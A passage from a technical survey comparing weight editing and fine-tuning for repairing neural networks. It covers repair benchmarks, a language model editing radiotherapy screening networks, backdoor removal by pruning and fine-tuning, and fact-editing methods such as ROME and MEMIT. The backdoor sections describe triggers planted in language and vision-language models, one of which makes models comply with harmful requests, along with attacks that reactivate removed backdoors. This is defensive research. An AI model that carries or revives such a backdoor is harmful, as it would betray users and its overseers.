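| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 92.05% | −2.65 | +0.50 | −2.16 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 91.34% | −0.38 | −1.27 | +0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 94.42% | −3.40 | −4.14 | −1.95 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 46.84% | +9.02 | +10.91 | +0.87 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 44.16% | +13.74 | +21.42 | +1.17 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 47.36% | +11.15 | +20.32 | −1.16 |
| MNIST | 99.45% | +0.06 | +0.17 | +0.08 |
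| Fashion-MNIST | 92.20% | +0.61 | +0.47 | +0.28 |

The large gains on CIFAR-100 are due more to the starting networks than to the tools. These architectures can do far better than 47% on CIFAR-100, so the networks were undertrained, and almost any sensible further training would have helped. On the well-trained CIFAR-10 networks, seven of nine repairs reduced accuracy. DeepRepair lowered accuracy by 4.14 points on one of them but left it almost unchanged in You and colleagues' study, which used a validation set to choose the final version. Song and colleagues ran the tools with default settings.

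Song and colleagues also measured how often a network's outputs satisfied a logical constraint, which requires the combined probability of certain groups of classes to be either very high or very low. DL2 raised this rate by 5 to 10 points on CIFAR-10, while DeepRepair lowered it by 9 to 13. In a separate test on recurrent networks, which process an input piece by piece, the retraining tool DeepState raised accuracy by 0.05 to 0.19 points, while RNNRepair lowered it by 0.06 to 0.33.

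*AIREPAIR* concludes that no tool was best everywhere, and its results support this. The evidence for its practical advice is weaker. It recommends trying direct weight modification first, at least for simple networks, because that approach needs no training data or graphics card, and it suggests retraining for networks with millions of parameters. But the only tool it tested in the direct weight modification category was Apricot, which trains many submodels on the training data and took more than nine days on CIFAR-10 in You and colleagues' study. *AIREPAIR* tested no method that locates and edits a few weights.

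Benchmarks of related kinds of repair have had similarly sobering results. *Repairing DNN Architecture Are We There Yet* evaluated tools that change a network's design, testing them on both real developer mistakes and artificial ones. Random search did about as well as the specialised tools and sometimes better, and every tool failed to find a fix on larger, more complex models. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, which combines five localisation techniques with three repair strategies, criticises earlier evaluations for overlooking that a fault can have several correct patches and for not checking whether a patch improved the model's performance.

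If no method is best in every case, a developer might still be able to predict which one suits a given network. Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Repairs and Breaks Prediction for Deep Neural Networks*, tried this with four repair methods and ten datasets. Their models use measures of the original network's confidence and uncertainty to predict what a method will fix and break. Choosing a method from these predictions met the developer's requirements in 16 of 24 cases and took 16% less time on average than a naive approach. Because the choice was wrong in a third of cases, a developer would still need to test the repaired network before using it.

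## Repairing networks whose faults were planted

When a repair fails on a natural error, the method may be poor, or the error may have no cause that a change to the weights could remove. Researchers can rule out the second possibility by planting the fault themselves, either by altering the training data or by damaging the weights directly. They then know the fault's cause and which inputs it affects, so they can generate thousands of those inputs and check a repair over the whole affected region. They can also include healthy networks to see whether a method leaves them alone. However, planted faults may be simpler than natural ones.

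### Radiotherapy networks with known flaws

In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks to screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Each network takes eight numbers, such as the prescribed tumour dose and the spinal cord dose limit, and either passes the request to automated planning or escalates it to a physicist. It has two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons each and 433 parameters (weights and biases).

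A written protocol requires escalation if at least one of four rules applies:

- The dose goal for the tumour exceeds the maximum dose allowed.
- Too much of the jawbone lies inside the target area to respect the jaw's dose limit.
- The limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy permits.
- A goal names a body structure that is missing from the file.

Nusrat and Nusrat planted flaws in 18 networks. In 12 of them, one rule never applied on its own during training. For example, every request that broke the jaw rule also broke the maximum-dose rule, so the network could ignore the jaw rule and still get every training example right. Three networks learned an outdated spinal-cord dose threshold that was 3 gray too lenient. The last three had a hidden trigger that made them send requests with a missing structure to automated planning if the target volume was between 212 and 216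 cubic centimetres.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, produced the repairs. It received the protocol and each network's weights, but no data, and it could not run code. It had to say whether the network followed the protocol and, if not, write new values for as few weights as possible. Nusrat and Nusrat took the idea from a blog post by Takehi and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra repaired the controller of a simulated car by changing 3.5% of its weights.

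Claude identified the flaw in 16 of the 18 networks, missing two of the three triggers. Its edits repaired all 16, reducing the error rate in each affected region to 0%. The edits changed a median of 3 parameters (range 1 to 53). Fourteen of the repairs broke no correct decisions among about 420,000 test requests. The other two, both for the spinal-cord threshold, broke 2 and 18 correct decisions, and each new error was an unnecessary escalation close to the threshold.

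#### How such small edits worked

The spinal-cord repairs changed only the constant terms of one to three neurons. Let $F$ be the lowest cord dose the anatomy permits and $L$ the requested limit. A neuron that compares them computes approximately

$$\text{ReLU}\left(w\,\frac{F-L}{10} + b\right)$$

so it switches on when $F-L$ exceeds $-10b/w$. With $w=1$ and $b=-0.3$, for instance, it switches on at 3 gray. Raising $b$ to zero makes it respond to any shortfall, as the protocol requires.

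Networks that ignored a rule usually needed a new detector for it. In each of four pilot networks that ignored the jaw rule, Claude built a detector from two first-layer neurons, one for each half of the rule, and a second-layer neuron that activated only when both halves applied. Eleven of the 12 neurons used had been active on fewer than 3% of requests. This helps explain why the edits did so little damage, since a detector built from rarely active neurons stays inactive unless the missing rule applies. By contrast, Arachne's edits disturb other inputs because they change weights that are already influential.

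However, these flaws were easy to find. A network that ignores a rule tends to have weak weights on that rule's inputs, and simply comparing weight sizes was enough to find the hidden rule in all 12 networks. The shifted threshold was also visible in single neurons. The study did not test faults spread over several neurons. Claude also failed to report a flaw that nobody had planted. The pilot networks let through about a quarter (24% to 28%) of requests where a missing structure was the only reason to escalate.

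#### Comparison with fine-tuning

Nusrat and Nusrat also fine-tuned each flawed network on 200,000 requests labelled according to the protocol. They tried two settings, with five runs per network. One used a constant, fairly high learning rate, and the other used the networks' original training schedule, in which the rate starts lower and falls gradually. A third method used a short script that was given the broken rule and wrote a detector for it, without checking whether this broke anything else.

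| Method | Networks repaired | Parameters changed | Correct decisions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's edits | 16 of 18 | 1–53, median 3 | 0–18, median 0 |
| Fine-tuning, original schedule | 18 of 18 | 432–433 | 0–114, median 3 |
| Fine-tuning, constant rate | 18 of 18 | 378–431 | 0–2,538, median 32 |
| Script told the broken rule | 18 of 18 | Not reported | 0–5,074 |

The first row covers only the 16 successful repairs. With the original schedule, fine-tuning took about three seconds and typically broke fewer than one decision in 100,000. It also repaired the two triggers that Claude missed. Fine-tuning at the constant rate was riskier. Similarly, in Sotoudeh and Thakur's digit experiments, a higher learning rate caused ten times as much damage.

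The fine-tuning data included the hidden failure region, so the network was trained directly on the inputs it had got wrong. The data also covered the rest of the input space, which protected the old behaviour much as replay does. Such data was available because a few lines of code can express the protocol and label any request. In most applications, people have to label each example, and nobody knows in advance which examples will expose the fault.

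Since both approaches broke almost nothing, the stronger argument for the edits is that a physicist can read and check three changed numbers. Fine-tuning changes nearly every number, so the only practical check is to test the network again. The edited networks needed testing too, as became clear when some edits went wrong.

#### Where editing failed

In the pilot networks, Nusrat and Nusrat restricted gradient training to the neurons that Claude had edited, leaving 22 to 66 parameters free. When those neurons were nearly idle, training learned nothing, because a ReLU neuron that outputs zero also has a gradient of zero. When the neurons were active, the best run caught 78% of the missed requests, and the runs changed 128 to 1,952 of 16,000 other decisions. Training all the weights for long enough caught at least 99.85% of the missed requests and changed at most four of the other decisions.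 Claude could use idle neurons because it worked out their new values from the protocol. A method that locates a few weights and then trains them by gradient descent may therefore fail even when a good edit to those weights exists.

Numerical precision caused a more dangerous problem. Some of Claude's detectors used weights as large as 20 million, probably because large weights make a detector switch sharply at its threshold. Many systems run networks in 16-bit arithmetic to save time and memory, and the usual half-precision format cannot represent numbers above 65,504. Every edit with a weight of 100,000 or more failed in this format. In most cases the output became undefined for every request. The network escalates a request only when its output is positive, so it sent them all to automated planning, including the three quarters it should have escalated. This happened to two of the 16 repairs,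 and a third, with weights of about 50,000, fell to 78.5% accuracy. All three had looked perfect at higher precision.

Even a tiny edit can break many correct decisions if the diagnosis is wrong. For one trigger network, Claude reached its time limit and had to answer immediately. It reported a nonexistent fault in the jaw rule and changed one parameter. The trigger remained, and the edit broke 1,181 correct decisions, all on requests that the network should have escalated. That is ten times as many as fine-tuning with the original schedule broke in its worst case. A similar false alarm on a healthy network led to a two-parameter edit that broke 2,018 decisions. Of the five healthy networks Claude examined, it cleared only two without being forced to answer.

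Testing would have caught these mistakes. Testing all 21 networks in the main study, including three healthy ones, against the protocol took 0.4 seconds and separated all the flawed networks from the healthy ones. This check is possible only when developers can write the required behaviour as code, and formal verification could then provide a stronger guarantee. Claude's method also required printing every weight in its instructions, which is impractical for networks with millions of parameters.

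### Repairing a damaged copy of a language model

A language model can work on a much larger network if it can run code to inspect the weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* with Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. In a copy of the model, they replaced eight rows of one weight matrix in layer 30 of 64 with random noise. The damaged copy answered none of its test problems correctly. The undamaged model then had to repair the copy, and was told only that some values were corrupt. It could run code on the damaged weights and test its edits on practice problems, but could not use gradient descent.

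The model first edited the earliest layers as the likely site of the fault, but this did not help. It then computed the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight in each of many matrices. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than about 162 in any other. The model capped the extreme weights in the damaged matrix at 15 times the median, and applied the same rule to 19 other matrices that it had flagged as possibly damaged.

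On 200 unseen mathematics problems, the repair raised accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Because Fan and colleagues knew where the damage was, they could test each part of the repair separately. Capping the weights in the damaged matrix alone raised accuracy to 55.0%, while capping only the weights in the other 19 matrices left the copy solving one problem in 200. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from correctly identifying the damaged matrix, and the unnecessary changes to the others lowered accuracy by 22 points.

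The repair did not recover the original weights. In the damaged rows, the new values were uncorrelated with the originals but about 20 times smaller than the noise. That was enough because the model could tolerate some disturbance in those rows. When Fan and colleagues were choosing how much noise to add, 20 or 60 times the normal spread of the weights barely affected accuracy on easy problems, and only 200 times the spread broke the model. Damage that strong is also easy to spot. A natural fault would rarely leave a weight 1,397 times the median, so this success provides little evidence about finding the weights behind an ordinary wrong answer. The three smaller models in the same family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights, failed to repair their own damaged copies. Fan and colleagues did not compare the edit with fine-tuning.

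### Removing backdoors by pruning or fine-tuning

Backdoors are also planted faults, but the defender usually does not know the trigger, so cannot include triggered inputs in the repair set. Most methods use a small sample of clean data. This makes backdoor removal a much harder test of fine-tuning than the radiotherapy study. Researchers measure accuracy on clean inputs and the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs for which the network gives the attacker's chosen output.

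*Pruning* removes selected neurons, or equivalently sets their outputs to zero. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) introduced a method that first removes the neurons that clean inputs activate least, since a backdoor may depend on them, and then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data to recover lost accuracy. Fine-tuning alone may leave such a backdoor intact, because neurons that are inactive on clean inputs receive no gradient. An attacker who expects pruning can move the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs do activate, but fine-tuning then changes those neurons. The combined method was meant to counter both kinds of attack.

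Later methods choose neurons differently. *Adversarial neuron pruning*, or ANP, makes small harmful changes to the neurons and removes those that prove most sensitive.

#### Results on image classifiers

The standard benchmark, *BackdoorBench* (2024), covers 12 attacks and 16 defences in 11,492 evaluations and reports how much clean accuracy falls when a defence repairs a backdoored network. As a control, *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applies the same defence to a nearly identical twin of each network, trained without a working backdoor. The drop in the twin's clean accuracy shows how much harm the defence does even when there is no backdoor to remove.

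The table gives their results for BadNets, an attack that uses a small fixed patch as its trigger. The network was a ResNet-18 variant trained on CIFAR-10, and the figures are averages over 11 runs.

| Method | Accuracy lost by the backdoored network | Accuracy lost by its clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 points | 0.1 points |
| Fine-pruning | −0.2 points (a gain) | 1.1 points |
| ANP | 6.5 points | 2.5 points |

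All three methods reduced the attack success rate to 5% or less in every run, and fine-tuning did so while harming the twin very little. But BadNets is an easy case. On four other attacks, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a related method, NAD, removed the backdoor in only one of 69 tests in total. ANP removed it in at least half of the tests for each attack.

The benchmark chose how much ANP pruned by measuring attack success on the test set, which a real defender could not do. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that did not need this measurement, the clean twin's accuracy loss rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points. Pruning can remove backdoors that fine-tuning on clean data misses, but a defender without the trigger may lose considerable accuracy.

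The amount of clean data also matters. A clean network lost 3.8 points when fine-pruned with 1% of the clean data and 0.3 points when fine-pruned with all of it.

Xu and colleagues also found that the benchmark undertrained its networks for three attacks because a planned reduction in the learning rate never took effect. Fine-tuning appeared to improve these networks while removing their backdoors, but it also improved their clean twins. For one of these attacks, WaNet, three fine-tuning methods raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.8 points under the original schedule, but lowered it by an average of 0.8 points after Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule. Undertraining distorts some comparisons of ordinary repairs in the same way.

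Results on small images often fail to carry over to larger ones. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. In their own experiments, with nearly 2,800 successful runs, most defences failed on ImageNet, either leaving the attack working or ruining accuracy on clean inputs. Only Metasift succeeded across all four architectures, and it works on the data before training, so it does not repair an existing network.

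Object detectors show a similar pattern. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) varied how much of the network fine-pruning removed and found that attack success fell only when clean performance dropped so far that the detector had largely stopped working.

#### Results on language and vision-language models

In text classification, pruning has had a modest advantage over fine-tuning. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) tested a trigger based on sentence structure. After plain fine-tuning, the trigger still flipped 41.7% of labels, and clean accuracy was 91.9%. Gradient-based pruning reduced the flips to 31.7%, which is still too high for practical use, with clean accuracy at 91.6%.

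Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, tested much larger models, which answer questions about images. They also introduced a weight edit, OrthoPurify, which relies on the public weights from before the model's last round of fine-tuning. Let $\Delta W$ be the change that this fine-tuning made to a weight matrix. OrthoPurify briefly fine-tunes the public weights on 64 clean examples and compares the main directions of that change with those of $\Delta W$. Directions that appear only in $\Delta W$ probably carry the backdoor. The edit removes them in one step:

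$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{backdoored}} - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}$$

The columns of $D$ are the suspect directions. The rest of $\Delta W$ stays unchanged, which preserves most of what the model learned from fine-tuning.

The table averages the results on question answering over six attacks. The score measures the quality of answers on clean images.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B: attack success | LLaVA-1.5-7B: clean score | Qwen3-VL-8B: attack success | Qwen3-VL-8B: clean score |
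|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 97.5% | 72.2 | 99.0% | 84.1 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 95.6% | 67.4 | 16.9% | 48.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 47.2% | 67.0 | 51.9% | 85.8 |
| ANP | 53.2% | 37.2 | 98.6% | 84.9 |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 71.3 | 0% | 83.5 |

Clean fine-tuning hardly weakened the attacks on LLaVA. It stopped most of the attacks on Qwen but destroyed much of that model's ability. The older methods were also erratic, which the averages don't show. On LLaVA, for example, fine-pruning eliminated one backdoor but left another with a 98% success rate.

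OrthoPurify is the most convincing weight edit here, although the comparison comes from its inventors, who had to adapt the other methods from image classifiers. It suits planted faults unusually well because the public weights provide a reference from before the attack, so it can isolate the change that contains the backdoor. A developer repairing errors that were present from the start has no such reference.

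Pruning a language model without that kind of guidance can be destructive. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested Antidote on models with a trigger that made them comply with harmful requests. On base models without safety training, Antidote's single round of pruning missed the backdoor and could cause the whole model to collapse.

#### Whether the backdoor comes back

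A low attack success rate does not prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained repaired image classifiers for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. Attack success returned to about 82% on average after repair with ANP and about 85% after FST, a fine-tuning method. Networks that had never had the backdoor did not learn it from the same training, so the repaired networks must have retained part of it.

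This attack requires access to the weights, but Min and colleagues also developed one that reactivates the backdoor by slightly altering the input. Pruning and fine-tuning were therefore similarly fragile on this test.

Fine-tuning after pruning can even restore a backdoor without an attacker's help, although fine-pruning includes this step to help remove the backdoor. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports that pruning alone left attack success rates of up to 70%, and that fine-tuning the pruned network recovered accuracy but often revived the attack. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate returned to 100%.

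One repair in Min and colleagues' study did last. When they fine-tuned the network on correctly labeled images containing the real trigger, attack success stayed low even after the further training. As in the radiotherapy study, fine-tuning worked well when its data included the failing inputs. A defender who does not know the trigger can try to reconstruct it. Min and colleagues' own method, PAM, trains on such reconstructions and made repairs more durable, but *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) points out that it works less well when triggers are hard to reconstruct.

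Another approach works without finding the original trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response, hoping that it will displace the unknown one, and then trains the model to forget it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this on language-model agents. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and the forgetting step removed nearly all the rest.

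## Changing facts in language models: weight edits against fine-tuning

A language model may give a wrong or outdated answer, such as naming a former president as the current one. Developers can correct it by using a formula to calculate new values for some weights, or by fine-tuning the model on the right answer. Most direct comparisons use Transformers with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, far more than the image classifiers in most repair studies have.

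Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle, is located in, Seattle". An edit replaces the object. Many tests use a false replacement, such as Paris, because the model cannot have learned it before the edit. These tests measure how well a method changes an answer.

### How ROME writes one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the editor ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact, using *causal tracing*. This method runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saves the network's internal activity. It then adds random noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle". Finally, it repeats the noisy run with the saved activity restored at one layer and one word fragment, and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

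Meng, Bau and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activity at layer 15, at the last fragment of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that fragment, feed-forward modules accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention, which moves information between words, for 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers look up facts about the subject.

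ROME treats the second weight matrix of such a module, $W$, as a store of keys and values. The activity entering the matrix is a key $k$, which represents the subject. The output $Wk$ is a value $v$, which represents what the model knows about that subject. To store a new pair, $k_*$ and $v_*$, ROME looks for the matrix $\hat{W}$ that disturbs the existing pairs least:

$$\min_{\hat{W}} \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

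The columns of $K$ and $V$ are the existing keys and values. The solution is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C = KK^{\top}$ summarises the existing keys, and ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text. The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the value the developer wants and the value the weight matrix currently gives. The update is rank-one, like the edit that Santurkar and colleagues applied to image classifiers.

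A small example shows what $C$ does. Suppose keys have two components, values have one, and $W = (1, 0)$. The subject's key is (1, 1), so its value is 1, and the developer wants 2. Suppose also that ordinary text uses the first component more, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula gives $\Lambda = 0.8$ and $\hat{W} = (1.2, 0.8)$, which produces the required 2. The value for another subject, with key (1, 0), shifts from 1 to 1.2. If the edit had ignored $C$, it would have added 0.5 to each weight, and the other subject's value would have shifted to 1.5.

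ROME obtains $k_*$ by placing each of about 50 random pieces of text before the subject's name and averaging the resulting activations. It finds $v_*$ by using gradient descent to adjust the module's output, with the weights fixed, until the model gives the new object. A penalty discourages changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", to limit the edit's effect on other facts about the subject.

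#### The first comparison with fine-tuning

Meng, Bau and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts. *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one. *Generalisation* applies the same test to rephrased prompts. *Specificity*, a form of locality, is the share of neighbouring subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle, for which the old object remains more probable. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

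In 2,000 separate edits to GPT-J, ROME achieved 99.9% efficacy, 99.1% generalisation and 78.9% specificity. Fine-tuning one layer achieved 100%, 96.6% and 10.3%, so the model also gave the new answer for most neighbouring subjects. Limiting how far each weight could move raised specificity to 78.6% but lowered generalisation to 47.9%.

ROME used more information than the fine-tuning baselines, which trained only on the new statement. ROME added random introductory text, which helps an edit work in different contexts, and the matrix $C$, which helps protect other facts. A fairer baseline would have included paraphrases and facts that should stay the same.

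The earlier benchmark, zsRE, could hardly detect damage to other facts. It checks one unrelated question per edit, and GPT-2 XL answered only 24.2% of these correctly before any edit. Accuracy stayed at 24.2% after ROME and fell to 23.2% after fine-tuning, although CounterFact showed a large difference between the two methods.

### From one fact to thousands

ROME stores each new fact exactly, and repeated edits interfere with one another. After 10,000 successive edits to GPT-J, its CounterFact score was only 50.3. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore developed MEMIT, which writes many facts at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes both methods as balancing the preservation of old facts against the memorisation of new ones. ROME requires the new value to be exact, whereas MEMIT only minimises the squared error,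 which allows one formula to handle a whole batch:

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

The columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the new keys and values, and $R$ contains the current errors. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant of about 15,000 that sets how strongly the formula protects old facts.

$C_0$ serves much the same purpose as replay. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) notes that gradient descent over everything a model should remember would take a lot of computation because that set is very large. The formula replaces the set with one summary matrix per layer.

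MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first calculates how the activity at layer 8 must change for the model to give each new answer. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of that change. MEMIT then recomputes the activity, and layer 4 supplies a fifth of what is still missing. This continues until layer 8 supplies the remainder.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 85.8 and fine-tuning a single layer scored 67.6. The fine-tuned model also produced highly repetitive text. MEMIT took 7.4 hours, and fine-tuning took 29 minutes. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, MEMIT scored 82.0.

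#### AlphaEdit: changing only unused directions

MEMIT trades accuracy on new facts against preservation of old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid this trade-off by restricting edits to directions that the old keys do not use. They collect old keys $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and construct a projection matrix $P$ for which $PK_0 = 0$. For any change $\Delta$,

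$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the matrix gives the same outputs for the old keys. The complete update is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I\right)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits and $I$, the identity matrix, comes from a penalty on large changes.

If the old keys in the two-weight example used only the first component, the projection would block any change to the first weight. Raising the second weight from 0 to 1 would produce the required 2 for key (1, 1) and leave the output for key (1, 0) at exactly 1. In real models, few directions are completely unused, so AlphaEdit also allows changes along directions that the old keys barely use. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only facts whose keys resemble those in the Wikipedia sample.

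Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100. AlphaEdit reached 98.9% efficacy and 94.2% generalisation, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. Fine-tuning also did better than MEMIT on both, at 83.3% and 67.8%. But AlphaEdit's specificity was 67.9%, down from 89.5% in the unedited model, so its projection did not protect many neighbouring facts. On GPT-J, where MEMIT already had 98.6% efficacy, AlphaEdit's main advantage was higher specificity, at 75.5% against 63.6%.

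### Fine-tuning on facts to change and facts to keep

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, gave fine-tuning the kinds of data that earlier baselines lacked. They minimised

$$-\sum_{(\pi,\,o)\,\in\,\mathcal{E}\cup\mathcal{P}\cup\mathcal{R}} \log p_w(o \mid \pi)$$

where $\pi$ is a prompt and $o$ its answer. The set $\mathcal{E}$ contains the new facts, $\mathcal{P}$ contains altered versions of their prompts, and $\mathcal{R}$ contains other facts, which help preserve the model's existing answers. The loss depends only on the answer, so the model does not also learn to produce the wording of the prompt.

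The fine-tuning data had 360,000 examples, which included 15 "paraphrases" for each of 10,000 edits and 20 random facts per edit from the dataset's training portion. The paraphrases were the original prompts with random text in front. GPT-J was fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of the full weights. The table shows the effect of each change on CounterFact. A low fluency score indicates repetitive text.

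| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 22.4 | 622 |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 85.8 | 620 |
| Fine-tuning on the new facts | 79.6% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 52.8 | 626 |
| With loss on the answer only | 97.1% | 62.1% | 34.7% | 54.3 | 564 |
| With paraphrases as well | 100.0% | 92.5% | 38.0% | 63.7 | 551 |
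| With random facts as well | 98.8% | 93.6% | 72.0% | 86.5 | 352 |

Adding paraphrases to the fine-tuning data produced most of the generalisation, and adding random facts nearly doubled specificity. With both additions, fine-tuning matched MEMIT. On zsRE, it scored 62.0, compared with 50.8 for MEMIT.

Fine-tuning on short factual statements taught the model to answer them but also damaged its writing. Adding a loss on ordinary Wikipedia text restored fluency to 609 and lowered the score only to 84.8. The model's text about edited subjects still resembled reference texts less than the MEMIT-edited model's did, with a similarity of 29.2 compared with 40.1.

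The random facts came from the same dataset as the test, although Gangadhar and Stratos removed any that appeared in the evaluation. They therefore probably prepared the model better for CounterFact's specificity test than for wider use. The set also seems to include false statements, since one of the two printed examples places Haines Borough, Alaska, in Nevada. A developer would need to check such data, or the repair could introduce new errors.

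ROME kept its lead in one setting, single edits to GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, where it scored 89.2 and fine-tuning scored 83.1, even though Gangadhar and Stratos replaced the random facts with 15 facts similar to the edited one. On zsRE, fine-tuning scored 51.4 and ROME scored 47.9.

### Testing a model with the answer in view

An edited model can score well and still answer questions incorrectly. CounterFact's main measures only compare the probabilities the model assigns to two objects. Other tests use *teacher forcing*. A model normally writes an answer fragment by fragment, and each fragment depends on the ones before it. Under teacher forcing, the test supplies the correct earlier fragments even if the model would have written something else. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that gets "Wilhelm" wrong still receives "Wilhelm" before it predicts "Conrad".

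In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this practice inflated results. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, and edited models to correct the models' wrong answers. Across six methods and three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, average success on single edits was about 96% under the usual test and 39% under realistic conditions. Success also fell on zsRE and CounterFact, to 44% and 56%, so the new questions do not explain most of the drop.

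They then changed the conditions separately, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results, arranged in order, show how much each condition contributes. The fine-tuning method, FT-M, trains one layer on the whole answer.

| Test condition, added to those above | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test with teacher forcing | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Task instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
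| Model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Another language model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Teacher forcing inflated success by 8 to 14 points, but for all three methods, success dropped most when the test stopped cutting the output to the length of the correct answer. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. A user would see that as a failure, but the edit may have stored the fact without training the model to stop. Training on an end-of-answer marker might fix this.

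Yang, Sun and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another. After editing with FT-M, the three models answered 53.1%, 45.4% and 22.9% of the edited questions correctly, compared with at most 0.2% after ROME or MEMIT. But the models edited with FT-M retained little else, with locality of 20.4% on one and below 8% on the others. MEMIT did better when it made all its edits in one batch, but no combination of method and batch size reached 30% after 1,000 edits to Llama 3.

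This result shows that the ranking in earlier papers depended on the test, although it does not make FT-M a good repair method. After many edits, a model changed with FT-M, supposedly a weak baseline, could answer far more of the edited questions than models changed with the specialised editors.

### Training one fact at a time or all together

In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning had a poor record partly because editing studies usually trained on each fact until the model had learned it, then moved to the next and never returned. Ordinary fine-tuning makes repeated passes through all the examples, so later facts are less likely to overwrite earlier ones.

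Both procedures used FT-M to train Llama 3 8B on 1,000 zsRE facts and updated the weights after each example. Training on one fact at a time produced 75.3% success on the edited prompts and 67.2% on paraphrases, while repeated passes produced 99.7% and 91.8%. For Mistral 7B, repeated passes raised success on the edited prompts from 41.1% to 100%.

To see the overwriting directly, the researchers divided the 1,000 facts into five groups. After training on one group at a time, the model recalled 51% of the first group and 96% of the last. When it was instead trained with repeated passes through all the facts, it recalled 97% to 99% of each group.

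FT-L, another fine-tuning method common in editing studies, did not improve and learned almost none of the facts with either procedure. It trains only on the last fragment of each answer, so a model can reach a low loss without learning the rest.

Repeated passes also left considerable damage to general ability, which Yang, Tang and colleagues measured as average accuracy on tests such as school mathematics, translation and general knowledge. Llama 3 8B scored 57.3% before editing and 39.3% after FT-M with repeated passes. Computing each update from several facts instead of one greatly reduced this drop. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, however, larger batches made FT-M worse. The two findings are compatible if batching helps only when training returns to each batch later.

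#### The comparison at 3,000 edits

Yang, Tang and colleagues combined repeated passes, batches and a choice of layer in a method called LocFT-BF, which trains one feed-forward matrix in layer 22 of Llama 3. They compared it with six editors on three models and three datasets, using 3,000 edits each time. The models generated answers without teacher forcing, and every method trained on answers with an end marker.

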